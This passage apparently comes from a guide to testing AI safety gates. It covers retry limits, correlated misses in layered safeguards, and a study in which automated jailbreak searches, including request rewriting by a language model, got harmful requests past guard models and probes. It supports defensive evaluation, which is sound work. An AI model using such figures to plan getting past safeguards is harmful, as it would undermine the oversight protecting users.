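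Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues then calculate how many attempts an agent could have during use before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. They count each try at a milestone as one attempt. The record supports a limit of 169 attempts (185 with a computer-assisted proof) if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps every milestone it has passed.

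The gap is easiest to see when all four milestones are equally hard. Given the 40 failures, the success rate could be as high as 8.8% per milestone. An agent that loses all its progress after a failure needs four successes in a row, which has a probability of 0.088⁴, or about 0.006%, from any given starting point. In 169 attempts, such a run could start at 166 places, so the chance of at least one is at most 166 × 0.006%, or just under 1%. An agent that keeps its progress needs any four successes, and the chance of getting them is already above 1% with 11 attempts.

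These figures hold only under three conditions:

- The agent has to pass the milestones in order, with no shortcuts and no progress beyond what the reset rule allows.
- Every try has to count towards the total.
- Whatever has happened so far, the chance of passing the next milestone must never be higher than the chance from the prepared state in the test.

The last condition is the hardest to meet, and the test doesn't check it. The condition fails if the agent learns from its failures, or if one hidden cause determines the outcome of every attempt. If a leaked password makes every step succeed and the attacker has it with probability r, the attacker passes two milestones with probability r rather than r². Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also cite work in which estimates from separate milestones were lower than the success rates on the whole task.

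Evaluating a gate should include finding out what happens after it stops an action. Suppose a gate misses 1% of harmful actions, an attack needs four actions to get through, and the attacker has 100 attempts. If each stop ends the session and undoes the earlier actions, the attacker's chance of success is about one in a million under the same conditions. If the attacker can retry the stopped action, the chance is 1.8%. Ending the session after a stop could therefore improve safety more than a much better classifier would, although every false alarm would then also end an honest user's session.

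### Gates in layers

Buyers often put two gates in a row and hope that the second will catch what the first misses. If two gates each have a true miss rate of 1% and their misses are independent, only 0.01% of harmful cases get past both. If they miss exactly the same cases, 1% get past both and the second gate adds nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for everything in between, where ρ is the correlation between misses by the two gates on the same inputs:

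$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

| Correlation ρ | Share that gets past both gates | Misses in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 11 |
| 0.3 | 0.31% | 31 |
| 1 | 1% | 100 |

Even a correlation ρ of 0.1 means the pair misses eleven times as often as it would if the misses were independent. Tests with no misses can't be used to estimate ρ, because estimating a correlation between misses requires observing some.

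A seller might test each gate on its own sample of 300 cases, find no misses, and multiply the two bounds of 0.99% to claim a bound of about 0.01% for the pair. That claim depends on the gates missing cases independently. Without that assumption, the two tests together give a bound of 0.5%, the same as a test of the pair on 600 cases with no misses. Anything that gets past both gates gets past each one, so each gate's miss rate is at least the pair's, and each of the 600 cases had at least that chance of showing a miss. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a result of this kind by Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) for systems that fail only when all their components fail.

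The 0.5% also holds only if each gate behaves in the stack as it does alone, which Alotaibi and Ahmed found is not always true. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model. The safeguards included a filter for unlikely text, a guard model, two probes that read the model's activations, and a prompt that encouraged refusal. They then ran an automated search for wordings that would get 100 harmful requests past each safeguard, some combinations, and the whole stack, three times each.

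The guard model provided nearly all of the protection, so the most informative comparison leaves it out. Attacks on the other six safeguards combined succeeded 57.3% of the time. Alotaibi and Ahmed had predicted 47.3%, the share of requests that got past all six when each was attacked separately. The best of the six alone let through 64.7%, so stacking gave less than half of the predicted improvement. They also tested four pairs, and none did better than its stronger member alone. On a second model, Llama 2, the stack of six let through 6.3%, compared with a predicted 1.3%.

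Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute such gaps to interactions between the safeguards, but some of the gap probably comes from luck in the search. With no safeguard, the search succeeded on 74% of requests, and two such runs had a correlation of 0.62. By the formula above, both runs would succeed on only about 67% of requests, which is a gap of about 7 points without any safeguards. One of the pairs shows a gap of the same size, 72% against a predicted 65%, although neither of its safeguards blocked any of the prompts from this search. The result is still a reason not to predict a stack's miss rate from separate attacks, but it is weak evidence that the safeguards interfere with each other.

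The evidence for interference is much better on false alarms, because the harmless prompts involved no search. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60 of 100 harmless prompts were refused by at least one of them, but the assembled stack refused 83. No safeguard refused the extra 23 by itself. Some safeguards change the prompt or the way the model answers, so later ones receive different input than they did alone. The stack refused 398 of a second set of 400 harmless prompts.

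Testing against a single kind of attack can also mislead a buyer about a stack. The guard model let through 3% of attacks from the first search. A second search, in which a language model rewrote the request, got past it 19% of the time with about a thirtieth as many tries. Alotaibi and Ahmed used two older models and single-message attacks, so their percentages are weak evidence about a current commercial product. But their separate and combined tests gave different results, which is a reason to test that product as a whole.

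The buyer should therefore test the stack as one gate, with its members in the order and at the thresholds that the company will use. A miss is then a harmful case that gets past every member, and a false alarm is a harmless case that any member stops. This takes no more cases than testing a single gate, since 299 harmful cases with no misses still show a miss rate of at most 1%. Separate tests can still find members that do nothing. On prompts from the attacks, four of the seven safeguards almost never changed the model's answer, and a buyer who drops such a member avoids its cost and its false alarms.

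### What to ask for in writing

The table lists what the agreement or the test report should state, with an example for the company's request classifier. The example uses the plan that allows one miss in 473 cases, from the section on test sizes.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Number of harmful cases, n | 473, not counting harmless requests |
| Number of misses, x | The count, with a pass mark of at most 1 |
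| Confidence level and side | 95%, one-sided, Clopper-Pearson |
| Population | Harmful requests in English from staff and customers, written this year by people who did not work on the gate |
| Sampling unit | One request per template, one attempt per request |
| Labelling | Two reviewers decide before the test which requests are harmful, and a timeout counts as a miss if the system would let the request through |
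| Frozen version and threshold | The model version, instructions, threshold and order of any layers, none of which change after the test starts |
| Stopping rule | The tester runs all 473 cases, with no extension and no retake |

The same report should include the false alarm rate, measured at the same threshold. If attackers can retry, the agreement should also specify the number of attempts and what the system does after a stop.

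The seller may not want to reveal the harmful cases, and the buyer may not want the seller to see them before the test. An outside tester can hold the cases and show both sides the misses afterwards. The buyer should also get a written statement of how many times the gate has already been tested on similar cases.
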